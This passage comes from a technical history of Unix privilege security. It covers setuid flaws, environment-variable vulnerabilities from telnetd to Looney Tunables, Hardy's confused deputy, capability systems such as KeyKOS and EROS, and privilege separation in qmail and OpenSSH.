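The fix in both cases was to use a call that sets all three IDs explicitly. Chen and colleagues also advised programmers to drop group rights before user rights, to read the IDs back after every change, and to confirm that an attempt to regain root fails. They proposed replacing the existing calls with three functions that drop rights temporarily, drop them permanently, or restore them. To test these functions, they rewrote OpenSSH, a program for logging in to other computers, and found that the functions could replace all fifteen of its ID-changing calls.

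Six years later, Tsafrir and colleagues looked for another vulnerable program to use as an example. The first one they examined, the mail server Exim, had the same flaw as Sendmail. They also found that the 2002 functions omitted supplementary groups, the additional groups a user may belong to. They published a more complete version and warned developers not to rely on it until others had reviewed it carefully.

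### Why careful programmers kept failing

Ramey blamed sloppy programming, which fits many of these cases. Bishop believed that programmers and administrators could prevent such attacks "with attention to detail". The papers record failures but not how often they happened, so they can't show what share of setuid programs ran for years without trouble.

Still, carelessness doesn't fully explain these failures. Experts made mistakes so often that the task itself was probably badly designed. Sendmail's developers made their second mistake while trying to make the program safer. Spencer's list of ways to avoid such mistakes recommended a check that was open to a race, and the manual pages described the calls incorrectly.

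Setuid programs are hard to secure partly because each one has to guard against the person who starts it. An ordinary program can trust the open files, current directory, resource limits and environment variables it inherits, because a user who tampered with them would only be attacking themselves. A setuid program inherits the same things, but the user may have set up any of them to attack it. The kernel is easier to secure because a calling program passes it a few arguments and it does its work in an environment of its own. Whoever writes a setuid program has to anticipate everything a user could have arranged, which Spencer could not list in full.

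When a program has more power than it needs, its bugs can do more damage. A bug in the password program should at worst corrupt some passwords, but because the program runs as root, the bug can give an attacker control of the whole machine. Spencer recommended running such programs under a private account. That works well for games but would help less with the password program, because anyone who can write to the password file can give themselves an account with root's user ID.

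A setuid program has to withstand every attack, because an attacker can keep trying. One flawed program that runs as root is enough to compromise the system, however good the others are, so Reeds was right to worry about their number. Removing a setuid program that nobody needs improves security more dependably than fixing its latest bug.

Bishop knew most of this in 1987 but still called setuid "the best solution possible", given how Unix handled protection. The alternatives he saw were sharing passwords widely or rewriting the kernel. Developers later tried to do without setuid, in projects such as Protego, but Unix systems kept using it. NetBSD's *setuid(7)* manual page is still Spencer's checklist, with a note at the top that it should be updated.

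## Environment variables and other inherited state, 1984 to 2026

When Reeds warned in 1984 about setuid programs that start a shell, his concern was the variables that the shell inherits from the user. A program inherits several other things as well, and whoever starts it can set them all beforehand:

| What a program inherits | What it is for | What the caller can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Environment variables | Settings such as the language, the time zone and where to look for libraries | How the program and its libraries behave |
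| Search path (itself a variable) | Finding other programs by a short name | Which program runs |
| Working directory | Finding files named without a full location | Which file opens |
| Open files | Reading input, writing output and reporting errors | Where the input comes from and where the output goes |
| Resource limits | Stopping one process from using up the machine | When a write or a request for memory fails |

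A privileged program that accepts these settings lets its caller influence how it runs, but resetting them all is difficult. In 2014 a reader of the news site LWN suggested giving every setuid program standard resource limits, so that it would run under conditions its developer had tested. zblaxell (2014), in *Setuid inherits ulimit?*, replied that no limit suits every machine. For example, a web host may put tight limits on its customers' scripts, and a script could get around them by calling a setuid mail program that ran with looser ones. zblaxell added that resource limits were a small part of what a caller controls, and that on Linux the full list was long and growing.

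### The loader's rules for setuid programs

Most programs use code from shared libraries, which are separate files that many programs can load. When a program starts, the dynamic loader finds its libraries and loads them into memory. Certain environment variables make the loader search other directories first or load an extra library. Developers use them to test a new version of a library without installing it. If the loader also applied them to a setuid program owned by root, any user could run their own code as root.

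The standard fix is for the loader to ignore such variables in setuid programs. The Linux manual page *ld.so(8)* calls this secure-execution mode. The loader enters it when a process's real and effective user IDs differ, as they do when an ordinary user starts a setuid program owned by root. It also enters this mode when a program gives Linux capabilities to a non-root process, or when a kernel security module requires it.

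In this mode the loader ignores or restricts dangerous variables and removes them from the environment, so the program doesn't see them or pass them on. The manual page lists 22. Some affect the loader itself, while others control where the C library looks for data such as time zone files. The rule protects every setuid program that uses the loader, even if its programmer has never heard of these variables.

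### Six flaws in thirty years

Telnet is a system for logging in to another computer over a network, and telnetd is the server that accepts the connections. A 1993 extension let the person connecting send environment variables, which many versions of telnetd passed to the login program. Both programs ran as root, so the real and effective user IDs matched and the loader accepted the variables. Hartman (1995) reported in *Telnet vulnerability* that an attacker could therefore become root by making the login program load the attacker's own library. The coordination centre CERT published an advisory, *Telnetd Environment Vulnerability* (1995), and the usual fix was for telnetd to remove a list of named variables before starting the login program.

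Shellshock, disclosed in September 2014, was a flaw in the Bash shell. Bash can pass functions, which are named pieces of shell code, to another copy of itself by storing them in environment variables. It recognised a function by the variable's contents, but kept reading past the end of the function and ran whatever came next. Chazelas (2014), in *Shellshock timeline*, dates the mistake to August 1989, so it went unnoticed for 25 years. Fedora Magazine's *Shellshock* describes two repairs, which make Bash stop where the function ends and look for functions only in variables with a special form of name.

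Shellshock didn't need a setuid program, because web servers put parts of a visitor's request into variables for the programs they start, and some of those programs start Bash. Edge (2014), in *Bash gets shellshocked*, blames the severity partly on the use of Bash in places where it may not make sense. The second repair works because a web visitor normally controls only the contents of these variables, while the server chooses their names. The 1995 telnetd had let its users choose the names too. When somebody objected that an attacker might also be able to choose the names in Bash's case, the security researcher taviso, in *CVE-2014-6271*, answered that this would be "game over by definition", since so many other variables are dangerous.

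PwnKit (2022) was a flaw in pkexec, a setuid program that lets authorised users run commands as another user. A program receives a list of arguments from its caller as well as variables, and pkexec did not check whether this list was empty. When it was, pkexec wrote past the end of the list into the variables stored next to it, and could restore one that the loader had just removed. *pwnkit* (2022), an advisory from the security company Qualys, dates the flaw to pkexec's creation in May 2009. Polkit, the project that maintains pkexec, corrected the program's handling of the argument list. OpenBSD was never exposed, because its kernel refuses to start a program with an empty list.

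The flaw disclosed in October 2023 was in the loader itself, which is part of the GNU C Library (glibc) that most Linux systems use. The loader reads performance settings called tunables from an environment variable. In setuid programs, it removed unsafe settings from this variable, and a badly formed value could overflow the memory set aside for the result. *CVE-2023-4911* (Abbasi, 2023) reports that this gave local users root on default installations of Fedora, Ubuntu and Debian. According to Qualys' *Looney Tunables* (2023), a fix to the code that removes unsafe settings introduced the mistake in April 2021. The first patch corrected how the loader handled the variable, and a later version of glibc stopped reading it in setuid programs.

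Needrestart is a tool that runs after software updates to find processes still using old files. Ubuntu Server has installed it by default since version 21.04, and it runs as root. To check a Python program, it copied an environment variable from that program's process and then started Python as root with the same setting. Needrestart read the variable from the process itself rather than inheriting it from an untrusted caller. Because the process could belong to any user, any user could choose code for root to run. Qualys' *Local Privilege Escalations in needrestart* (2024) dates the flaw to April 2014, and Ubuntu (2024) gives version 3.8 as the first without it.

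The last flaw was again in telnetd, this time GNU's version. It took a user name from a variable sent by the person connecting and passed it unchecked to the login program, which could mistake a specially written name for an option to skip the password. Josefsson (2026), in *GNU InetUtils Security Advisory*, dates the mistake to March 2015, almost eleven years before somebody reported it in January 2026. The fix cleans every outside value that telnetd passes to the login program in this way, though Josefsson's first recommendation is not to run telnetd at all. Attackers were already exploiting the flaw by 27 January, according to a US government assessment included in GCVE's *CVE-2026-24061* (2026).

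### Why lists of dangerous variables fall behind

The loader's list did reasonably well in these cases. None of the six flaws came from a variable that someone had forgotten to list. Three of them (Shellshock, needrestart and the 2026 telnetd flaw) involved programs that the rule didn't cover, because no user ID changed when they started. The 1995 flaw got past the rule for the same reason, even on systems where the login program was setuid. In the other two, bugs in setuid programs or in the loader undid the protection.

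Where the loader's rule doesn't apply, the programmer has to decide which variables to remove, and lists do this badly. In 1995 CERT distributed a small program that removed dangerous variables before starting the login program. Its author revised the list on each of the next two days to cover Linux. Hartman found several "almost solutions", patches that looked right but that an attacker could still bypass. Hartman's own first sample patch missed one of the two places where telnetd set variables.

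Even the loader's developers were sometimes slow to protect setuid programs. Glibc 2.1 added a variable that makes the loader print debugging information, but the loader didn't ignore it in those programs until version 2.3.4.

The glibc developers also changed their minds about the GLIBC_TUNABLES variable. *Drop GLIBC_TUNABLES in setxid processes* (Poyarekar, 2017) added it to the list of variables that glibc removes in setuid programs, so that unsafe settings wouldn't reach the programs they start. On the day of the 2023 disclosure, *Propagate GLIBC_TUNABLES in setxid binaries* (Poyarekar, 2023) took it off the list in glibc 2.38, because some settings had to get through. Seven weeks later, Zanella and Poyarekar (2023), in *elf*, stopped sorting safe settings from unsafe ones and made setuid programs ignore all tunables. They argued that the old approach required somebody to check whether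 each setting was safe. *ld.so* (Göttsche and Jarno, 2025) confirms that the change reached users in glibc 2.39.

A list of dangerous variables can go out of date when another program changes, as happened with GNU's telnetd. In February 2026, two weeks after the January repair, Ron Ben Yizhak of the security company SafeBreach reported that another variable could make the login program skip the password. The variable belonged to a feature that the login program's developers had recently added. Telnetd's developers responded by having telnetd remove that variable too. Justin Swartz then found that variables for language and character sets could still make the login program load an attacker's library, much as in 1995. In *Telnetd Vulnerability Report*, Solar Designer (2026) quotes both reports and agrees with Swartz that lengthening the list again would not be a proper repair.

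Whoever writes such a list has to know every variable that affects the program being started or any of its libraries, in this version and later ones. Other people write those libraries and have no particular reason to tell telnetd's developers about a new variable.

The Linux kernel documentation's *No New Privileges Flag* calls the loader's special treatment of variables one of several "ad-hoc fixes". Starting a program can give it rights its parent didn't have, so something has to stop the parent from subverting it. The loader's list blocks one way of doing that. Another rule stops ordinary users from changing which directory a process treats as the top of the file system, since a setuid program might then read a false password file, and a third concerns debuggers. Each rule blocks a method that somebody had already thought of, but the flag, no_new_privs, prevents a program from starting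 with rights its parent didn't have.

### Starting from an empty environment

The alternative to removing dangerous variables is to start with none and add only those the program needs, which follows Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults. If the programmer leaves out a variable the program needs, something stops working and a user complains. But if the programmer is removing dangerous variables and misses one, nothing visibly breaks, and an attacker may be the first to notice.

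People suggested this for telnetd in 1995. The objection, in Hartman's memo, was that anything not tailored to a particular operating system would make the feature less useful. David Borman, whose telnet software many vendors had adapted, accidentally released a version that ignored all the variables users sent, which Hartman called secure. Four days later Borman replaced it with one that removed a list of variables.

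In November 2001, Solar Designer had a telnetd that accepted only approved environment variables, using a list of names borrowed from another Linux version. Solar Designer raises the possibility that some Linux distributions lost this protection when they switched to GNU's telnetd. GNU changed its telnetd in April 2026 to ignore every variable it receives unless the administrator has allowed it by name, according to the release notes in *inetutils-2.8 released with 2 CVE fixes* (Coopersmith, 2026).

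An approved variable can still have a dangerous value. The January 2026 flaw involved the variable for the user's name, which a login server would very likely approve. Swartz therefore recommended checking the values as well, and Solar Designer's version rejects values that are too long or contain a slash.

A privileged program also has to clear its environment early enough. Pkexec clears its variables, but only after running the code that contained the PwnKit flaw. Clearing variables also leaves the working directory, open files and resource limits as the caller set them.

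In a comment posted more than seven years before PwnKit became public, zblaxell argued that it is easier and safer to start a process from a well-defined environment than to restore one from a state that an attacker chose. A service already running as root can do this by accepting a request and starting the program itself. The comment singled out pkexec, which already asked such a service whether the user had permission but still ran the command in an environment inherited from the caller.

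### Passwords and keys in variables

Inherited variables can also expose secrets. When programmers keep passwords or API keys (strings that identify a customer to an online service) in a shell's environment variables, every program they start from that shell gets a copy, including coding agents.

Programmers have good reasons to keep keys in environment variables. The usual alternative used to be writing the key into the source code, which puts it in every copy of the project and in its history. A variable keeps the key separate from the code, so a programmer can publish the code, or switch it from a test database to the real one, without editing it. Every common programming language can read environment variables, and hosting services provide a place to set them.

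Variables are also safer than command-line arguments, which other users can usually see in the list of running processes. Linux normally shows a process's variables only to root and to programs running under the same account. Unix didn't always have this restriction. In 1995, one of Hartman's tests used the process list to see the variables of a login program that belonged to root.

An environment variable protects a key fairly well from other accounts, but hardly at all from programs running under the same account. Building a large project can start hundreds of programs, and any of them could read the key without opening a file or asking permission. Some programs also expose the key by accident, because they include all their variables in crash reports or logs that other people may read. Deleting the variable from the shell doesn't remove it from programs that are already running, because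 they have their own copies.

A telnet server could ask a user's telnet client for the value of an environment variable, and the client would send it even if the user hadn't marked it for sending. Solar Designer fixed this in November 2001 with a patch derived from Red Hat's, but the GNU client kept sending unmarked variables until April 2026.

The simplest improvement is to set the variable for a single command instead of for the whole shell. That command's children still inherit it unless the command removes it before starting them.

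Another option is to keep the key in a file that only one account can read. Other programs under that account can still open the file, but they have to find it first, and a sandbox can hide it from them. The parent can also open the file and pass only the open file to the child that needs it. The child can then have the kernel close it automatically before another program starts. Passing the open file gives much better control, but both programs have to support it.

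On Linux servers, the service manager systemd can keep a service's secrets out of the environment by putting them in a directory set aside for that service. An environment variable still tells the service where the directory is. In the February 2026 telnetd flaw, telnetd let the person connecting set that variable, and the login program trusted it. Moving secrets into files therefore doesn't remove the need to control what a privileged program inherits.

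Larger organisations often use a secrets manager, a service that gives out keys on request. It can record each request, refuse some, and issue keys that expire within an hour, which limits the damage from a leak. But a program has to prove its identity to get a key, and the credential it uses for that is often in an environment variable.

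## Ambient authority and the confused deputy, 1988 to 2003

Setuid programs and telnet servers act for users who have fewer rights than the programs do. Programmers patched such programs one at a time for years before Norm Hardy named the fault that many of them shared, in a 1988 article about a compiler.

### Hardy's compiler

In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy tells "a nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier. It took place at Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's operating system protected files much as Unix did.

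Tymshare kept its compiler in a system directory called SYSX. Users could ask the compiler for debugging output and name the file to put it in. Tymshare's programmers also had the compiler collect statistics on which language features people used and record them in a file called STAT, also in SYSX. So that the compiler could write to STAT, they gave it a "home files license", which let it write to any file in its own directory.

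SYSX also held the company's billing records, in a file called BILL. One user learned this name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. When the compiler tried to open BILL for writing, the operating system checked the compiler's rights, found the licence and opened the file. The compiler then overwrote the billing records.

Every permission check gave the result its designers intended. The user had no right to write to BILL, but the compiler did, and it was the compiler that asked the operating system to open the file. Hardy's diagnosis is that the compiler had authority from two sources, its licence and the user who ran it, and could not specify which one a request relied on. It needed the licence only to write the statistics, and should have written debugging output with only the user's rights.

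The obvious repair is to have the compiler check the file name first. Hardy goes through the possible checks and rejects each one:

| Check added to the compiler | Why it doesn't work |
|---|---|
| Refuse files outside the user's own directory | Users have good reasons to send output elsewhere |
| Refuse anything in SYSX | The directory didn't have that name when the programmer wrote this code, and some users may be entitled to write there |
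| Refuse BILL by name | SYSX holds other sensitive files, and each new one would mean changing the compiler |

The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until somebody gave the compiler a licence. To notice the problem, that person would have had to examine every place where the compiler wrote a file.

A narrower licence that let the compiler write only to STAT, as the principle of least privilege recommends, would have protected the billing records. But a user could still have destroyed the statistics by naming STAT as the file for debugging output. Miller and colleagues retell the story with a compiler that needs to write to BILL to record charges. The attack still works on that compiler, even though it has no excess rights to remove.

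Tymshare added a system call that let a program "switch hats", choosing its own authority or its user's before opening a file. A setuid program does much the same when it takes on the user's ID. This fixed the compiler, but some applications soon needed more than two kinds of authority, and the system also had rights over things other than files. The rules for opening a file kept growing, and when Hardy last wrote them down they contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

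### Handing over the right together with the name

Hardy's preferred solution was the object capability, an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and grants the right to use it. The term "capability" comes from a 1966 paper by Dennis and Van Horn, according to Shapiro (2004), in *Thinking About Capabilities*. (Linux's capabilities, the pieces of root's power, are a different thing.)

With object capabilities, the compiler permanently holds one capability, for STAT. A user who wants debugging output passes the compiler a second capability, for the output file. The compiler writes its statistics through the first and the debugging output through the second. A user with no right to BILL has no capability for it to pass, and can't give the file's name instead because the compiler no longer accepts names. If the user is entitled to write to BILL, the request succeeds, and the compiler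 doesn't need to check the user's rights in either case.

Tymshare began developing an operating system on this principle in 1975, and it was running customers' applications by January 1983. The system, KeyKOS, relied on capabilities, which it called keys, for all its protection, as Bomberger, Frantz and colleagues explain in *The KeyKOS Nanokernel Architecture*. Only the kernel could read the bits that made up a key, so programs could copy the keys they held but couldn't forge new ones. A program used a key by sending a message through it, and the message could carry other keys. A program couldn't contact another program without a key to it. The kernel didn't need to identify the responsible user. It had about 20,000 lines of C, less than half the size of the code in Multics's ring 0, though it left files and directories to ordinary programs.

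Unix has something close to this. When a process opens a file, the kernel gives it a number called a file descriptor, which it uses for later reads and writes. *The Confused Deputy*, a set of lecture slides from UT Austin, solves Hardy's problem with a small launcher program that opens the debugging file and passes the descriptor to the compiler. But a Unix compiler can still open other files by name, so the solution works only if the compiler's programmer avoids opening files using names supplied by the user.

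Capabilities don't prevent every confused deputy attack. Miller and colleagues point out that a program with separate capabilities could still go wrong by trying each one until one worked. Rajani, Garg and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, later proved that capabilities stop many of these attacks but can fail when an attacker influences which of the deputy's own capabilities it uses. For example, a service might hold capabilities for all its customers' files and choose one by the account number in a request. An attacker who sends another customer's number can make the service write to that customer's file without passing it any capability. Rajani and colleagues found restrictions on programs that would prevent this, but these made their programming language useless for almost any practical purpose.

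The fault still turns up in new software. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Type-Confusion Security*, describe a service for exchanging digital tokens that asks each customer for a function it can call to collect payment. An attacker who can't call the service's own payment function directly supplies that function instead, so the service calls it and pays out when it should be collecting. Ren and colleagues call capabilities the classic solution and propose an alternative they consider less error-prone, in which the service marks the call as coming from an untrusted context and the payment function refuses marked calls. They have a computer-checked proof that their checks stop such attacks in a small model language.

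### The dispute over capabilities

By the time Hardy's article appeared, researchers had published several reasons to avoid capabilities. In 2003, Miller and colleagues collected three of these reasons and called them myths. The mildest myth was that capabilities offered nothing new. In 1971, Lampson had described access rights as a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each resource. An access control list stores one column and a list of capabilities stores one row, so the two seem to hold the same information.

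Miller and colleagues replied that such a table shows who has which rights at one moment, but not how rights change or how a program refers to a resource. With access lists, a program supplies a name and the system looks for a matching right, which is how Hardy's compiler went wrong.

Rajani and colleagues confirmed the difference between access control and capabilities by giving one small language a set of rules for each. Suppose a program may write to A but not to B, and tries to store a reference to B inside A. The access control rules allow this because the program writes only to A, but the capability rules forbid it because the program may not even hold a reference that it isn't entitled to use. Access control allowed every program that capabilities did and some others, so the two are not equivalent, though this doesn't show which is better.

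A more serious objection was that capability systems couldn't confine a program. Earl Boebert argued in 1984 that they couldn't enforce the military rule against copying secrets into less secret files. In his example, an unclassified program has a capability to write to an unclassified file, and stores a copy of that capability in the file. A secret program can read unclassified files, so it can get the capability and use it to write secrets to the file, where unclassified programs can read them.

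The argument assumes that a capability can go anywhere that data can. In KeyKOS and most other capability systems, the kernel treats reading a capability and reading data as different operations. The system can therefore let the secret program read the file's data but not any capabilities in it, and the attack fails. Researchers later proved formally that a system with these separate controls can enforce both confinement and the military rule. Paul Karger, one of the officers who had broken into Multics, wrote in his 1988 thesis that capability systems had a "fundamental inability" to solve the confinement problem, but he also acknowledged there that KeyKOS had solved it.

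Boebert was right about systems in which a capability is just a string of bits with no further protection. An API key in an environment variable has this weakness, because any program that can send text can pass it on. Separating capabilities from data doesn't close Lampson's covert channels, because they don't depend on capabilities.

The remaining objection was that nobody could take a capability back. Only the holder can give one up, but the owner of a file can avoid handing out a direct capability for it. The owner creates a small intermediary that forwards requests to the file, gives the other person a capability for the intermediary, and keeps a separate capability that switches the intermediary off. Switching it off makes the other person's capability useless, along with any copies they passed on. David Redell described this method in 1974, and KeyKOS and its successor, EROS, both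 used a technique to keep the extra step fast.

Miller and Shapiro write in *Paradigm Regained* that earlier analyses covered only how rights were arranged, and so had "proven" that capability systems couldn't do such things. The analyses left out the intermediary because it limits access through its behaviour as a program.

The intermediary works only if the owner sets it up before sharing the file, and it doesn't show who has access, as an access list does immediately. Gligor (1979), in *Review and Revocation of Access Privileges Distributed Through Capabilities*, treated finding the holders as a separate problem and solved it by having the system record how capabilities spread from one holder to the next. Because capabilities need this extra record, an administrator who has to report who can read the payroll could reasonably prefer an access list.

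Miller and colleagues were right that capability systems could confine programs and withdraw access, since working systems did both, but they had less success persuading people. The USENIX Security conference rejected their paper, and Miller (2003), in *Notice of New Thread*, invited others to discuss "our failure to convince". Habitat Chronicles (2017), a blog sympathetic to capabilities, attributes this partly to academic tribalism and people's dislike of hearing that they are doing everything wrong, but existing software was probably a bigger obstacle.

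### What it cost to run existing software

In 1990 Key Logic, which had taken over KeyKOS, started building KeyNIX, a layer that would let KeyKOS run Unix programs. One developer wrote it in six months, in about 16,000 lines of C. It had no networking and supported only the system calls the chosen programs needed, but compilers, shells and a windowing system ran on it unchanged. Programs built for Mach 2.5, the Unix-compatible system that came with the same machine, had to be relinked with new start-up code.

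Key Logic compared the speed of the two systems:

| Test | KeyNIX | Mach 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Opening and closing a file | 714 a second | 2,777 a second |
| Copying a process, which then exits | 64 a second | 10 a second |
| Replacing a process's program | 151 a second | 12 a second |
| Sending data between processes and back | 0.59 MB a second | 1.05 MB a second |
| Writing and reading a 1 MB file ten times | 4 seconds | 26 seconds |

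Key Logic was testing its own product and called the comparison limited. Still, the results aren't evidence that capabilities are inherently slow. KeyNIX opened files slowly because its developer, as an experiment, had made each file's record a separate process. Bomberger and colleagues thought this would be easy to change. In *EROS*, Shapiro, Smith and Farber (1999) found that their system's basic operations performed about as well as similar ones in Linux.

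The bigger drawback was that existing programs gained little from running on a capability system. On the Linux kernel mailing list, developer Ted Ts'o (tytso, 1999) thought capabilities would improve security but break compatibility with Unix. Linux had grown quickly because it could reuse Unix tools, and a pure capability system would lose them. A compatibility layer would bring them back, but programs inside it would get none of the benefits of capabilities. Someone would have to persuade application programmers to rewrite their programs to get those benefits.

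Shapiro, who had built EROS, replied the next day that many Unix calls already took file descriptors, which he counted as capabilities. But he agreed that a system could either support secure collaboration between programs or run Unix applications: "Pick one, because you cannot do both." He added that a compatibility layer worked surprisingly well for most everyday tasks. Such a layer can protect everything outside it from the programs inside, but those programs can access one another's files as freely as they could on Unix.

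EROS never had enough software of its own to make the choice easy. In June 1999 it was fast, but Shapiro (1999) reported that it had minimal applications and still needed software for internet connections. The company that owned KeyKOS had more or less disappeared. The Coyotos project later replaced EROS, and LinuxSecurity reported plans to give it a Linux emulation layer. Langley (2005), in *A Practical UNIX Capability System*, judged the existing capability systems excellent but too hard to adopt, and built one on Linux instead.

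### One person per machine

KeyKOS's designers wanted to protect time-sharing customers who didn't trust one another, but personal computers usually had only one user. Early ones running MS-DOS or the original Macintosh system had no protected accounts, and any program could change anything on the disk. In 2001 Windows XP and Mac OS X brought separate accounts and a protected kernel to many home users. The permission rules were still designed to protect users from other people on the same machine.

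Those rules often failed to protect even the operating system on Windows XP, where many people used an administrator account all day. On any computer with one user, the rules left that user's files open to every program the user ran, as on the developer's laptop.

Hardy had mentioned this in 1988 as the "companion problem" to the confused deputy. Anyone who starts a program gives it all their authority, which is all that a Trojan horse (a program that does something harmful besides the job its user wanted) needs. Hardy's user exploited the compiler's rights, whereas a Trojan horse's author exploits the rights of whoever runs it. Ambient authority makes both possible, because neither program has to show that a right was meant for the purpose at hand.

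Time-sharing users faced this problem too, but they tended to use software that an administrator had installed. Personal computer owners installed software themselves, from disks and later from the internet, so they ran far more programs written by strangers.

One remedy is to give each program its own account, as phones later did with a user ID for each app. Miller and colleagues note that administrators sometimes did this on ordinary computers, but it doesn't separate two running copies of one program. A word processor showing a stranger's document would have the same rights as another copy showing the user's diary. Users also generally couldn't create accounts themselves.

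Capabilities can make that distinction. When a user picks a document in a file-opening window, the system could give the word processor access to that document and none of the user's other files. The user has to choose the file anyway, so this adds no steps. It would help less with backup programs and search tools, which need to read nearly everything, or with compilers, which may need hundreds of files that nobody wants to pick one by one.

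Most desktop programs, however, expected to open files by name, so they would have needed changes to work with capabilities. *Capability security systems under Linux*, a comment on the news site Slashdot, describes Plash, a project that tried to avoid those changes by starting ordinary Linux programs with access to nothing and giving them a modified C library. The commenter expected such a system to be slower than EROS and less trustworthy, because its security also depended on all of Linux. Capsicum later built a related design into the FreeBSD kernel.

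## Splitting programs into parts with fewer rights, 1997 to 2013

Capability systems required programmers to rewrite their software for a new kind of operating system. Privilege separation takes less work. It divides a program so that most of its code runs under an account that can do very little, while a small part keeps the powerful rights. The Unix kernel doesn't have to change, because it has always protected one account's processes from another's.

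### qmail's separate accounts

Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician at the University of Illinois at Chicago, started writing the mail server qmail in December 1995 because he was tired of Sendmail's security holes. Sendmail had 41,000 lines of code, and a minor bug in any of them could give an attacker control of the whole machine. In *Some thoughts on security after ten years of qmail 1.0*, Bernstein (2007) counts fourteen security holes that Sendmail's users learned of in 1996 and 1997, and says he stopped counting after that.

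Qmail is a set of small programs that run under several accounts. Separate programs receive messages from the network, manage the queue and send mail to other sites, and none of these runs as root. To deliver mail to a user on the same machine, qmail starts a delivery program under that user's ID. When this program reads the user's forwarding instructions, the kernel checks permissions as usual. Sendmail did this checking in its own code, and Bernstein had once noticed that it occasionally ran his forwarding program under somebody else's ID. Qmail's delivery program is unlikely to become a confused deputy because it has only the rights of the user whose mail it delivers.

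In March 1997 Bernstein offered $500 to the first person to publish a security hole in qmail. Ten years later more than a million mail servers ran qmail, he knew of four bugs in its 1.0 releases, and nobody had claimed the money. He raised the offer to $1,000.

Bernstein wrote that qmail had survived because it had so few bugs, and that minimising privilege by using separate accounts "didn't help at all". An attacker who took over the program for outgoing mail couldn't become root, but could steal or alter every message the site sent. That would still be a disaster, and somebody would still have to fix the bug. He had come to think the principle of least privilege was "fundamentally wrong", because it might reduce the damage from a security hole but almost never removes the hole.

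Bernstein's alternative was to put code where its bugs can't hurt the user at all. For example, he would run a program that converts a compressed image into a bitmap under an unused user ID, in an empty directory and with limited memory, and stop it from opening files or starting other processes. Someone who takes over the program with a malicious image can then choose the resulting bitmap, but they could already do that by sending a different image. The method works less well for a program that handles data from several sources, such as a mail reader, because one message might corrupt another inside the same process.

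Bernstein was right that keeping an attacker away from root isn't the same as protecting the user, and the difference matters most on a machine with one user. But "fundamentally wrong" goes too far, since a hole that exposes one site's outgoing mail is better than one that exposes everything. His comparison was also selective. Bortzmeyer (2010), in *Quelques pensées de Bernstein sur la sécurité*, complains that Bernstein criticized only Sendmail and ignored Postfix, Exim and Courier. Postfix also divides its work among several processes, so its record would have been a better test of how much the division contributes.

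Qmail's own record later got worse. Bernstein's review mentions a counter that could overflow, which he considered harmless because memory limits kept it small. Georgi Guninski had reported several such overflows in 2005, and in 2020 the security company Qualys showed that one of them was exploitable in a default installation. The attacker could act as almost any user but not as root, so the separate accounts seem to have been worth something after all. Qmail still does well by the criteria for having held up, because its author promised money for a breach, attackers had 23 years to try, and the failure was a coding error with a small patch.

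### A login through OpenSSH

OpenSSH lets people log in to another computer over a network. Its server needs root's rights to start a session for any user, but it also has to process data from people it hasn't yet identified. Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003), in *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, describe how they split the server so that each connection gets a monitor, which keeps root's rights, and a child, which talks to the network. The child runs under an otherwise unused user ID and can reach only an empty directory that it can't write to.

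A login then goes as follows:

1. The child and the user's computer agree on encryption keys. The server must prove its identity by signing some data with its private key. The child doesn't have this key, so it sends the data to the monitor and receives a signature.
2. The child passes on the user name. The monitor looks it up, remembers it and replies whether it is valid.
3. The child passes on the password, or a signature made with the user's key. The monitor checks it and decides whether the login succeeds.
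4. The child hands over the state of the connection, including its encryption keys and packet counters, and exits.
5. The monitor starts a new child under the user's own ID and gives it this state.
6. The new child asks for a terminal. Setting one up takes root's rights, so the monitor does it and passes the child an open file descriptor.

The handover is needed because Unix doesn't let a process without root's rights take on another user's ID. At each stage of the login, the monitor accepts only the requests that make sense at that stage, and it shuts down if it receives any other. An attacker who takes over the first child can't obtain the private key or skip the password check.

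After the split, two thirds of the code, including the libraries OpenSSH used, ran without root's rights. Excluding those libraries, the share was three quarters. Provos and colleagues changed about 950 of OpenSSH's 44,000 existing lines and added about 3,000. A login took 0.775 seconds before the split and 0.777 after, which is not a meaningful difference.

"Preventing Privilege Escalation" estimates that two thirds of future bugs in OpenSSH would no longer lead to privilege escalation, assuming bugs are spread evenly through the code. Its review of five real flaws is better evidence. Three would have given root to anyone who could connect, and two to anyone who could log in. In the split version of OpenSSH, the first three give an attacker only a process that can do almost nothing, and the other two give users only the rights they already had. One flaw was in zlib, a compression library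 written by other programmers, so auditing OpenSSH's own code would not have found it.

At first, the child process could still connect to other machines or use up memory, and the design depended on the kernel having no exploitable bugs. OpenSSH's developers later put the child in a sandbox. Privilege separation had been on by default for almost 15 years when OpenSSH *release 7.5* made it mandatory in March 2017.

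The split doesn't help when the bug is in the monitor. OpenSSH's *release 9.8* (2024) fixed a critical flaw that could let an attacker run code as root. When somebody took too long to log in, a timer signal interrupted the server and triggered code that called functions that aren't safe to use in the middle of another operation. Spencer's checklist had warned about badly timed signals in 1987. According to Solar Designer, the OpenSSH flaw was a bug from 2006 that had come back.

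A week after that release, Solar Designer disclosed a closely related flaw in Red Hat's version of OpenSSH. This one was in the unprivileged child, "so immediate impact is lower". Nearly the same mistake rarely appears on both sides of a boundary, and the comparison favours privilege separation. It also supports Bernstein's point, because both flaws still needed a patch.

The developers have since divided the server further. In June 2024, OpenSSH's *Call for testing* announced the split of the server into a small program that listens for connections and another that handles each session. *Release 10.0* moved the login code into a third program, so that it no longer shares memory addresses with the code for the rest of the session. On Linux, the server used to log an error and carry on if it failed to switch on its sandbox. Since *release 10.4* (2026), it stops instead.

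OpenSSH's split has held up well. Attackers have had strong reasons to break it for more than twenty years, its developers treat a breach as a security bug, and the known failures were coding errors. Attackers may now find such errors faster. OpenSSH's *release 10.5* (2026) reports many bugs found with AI, some of which other researchers later found independently. The developers are releasing fixes more often as a result.

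Few other programs went this far. Kilpatrick (2003), in *Privman*, wrote that existing ways of writing secure Unix software weren't gaining acceptance, and offered a library to make splitting programs easier. Someone still had to work out which rights each part of a program needed.

### Chromium's sandbox

A browser runs code from every site its user visits. In 2007 most browsers ran as a single process with the user's full rights, so a bug in the code that decodes images could expose all the user's files. Google released Chrome in 2008, and that October the Chromium Blog (2008) announced that Chrome's sandbox was on for every platform the browser then supported.

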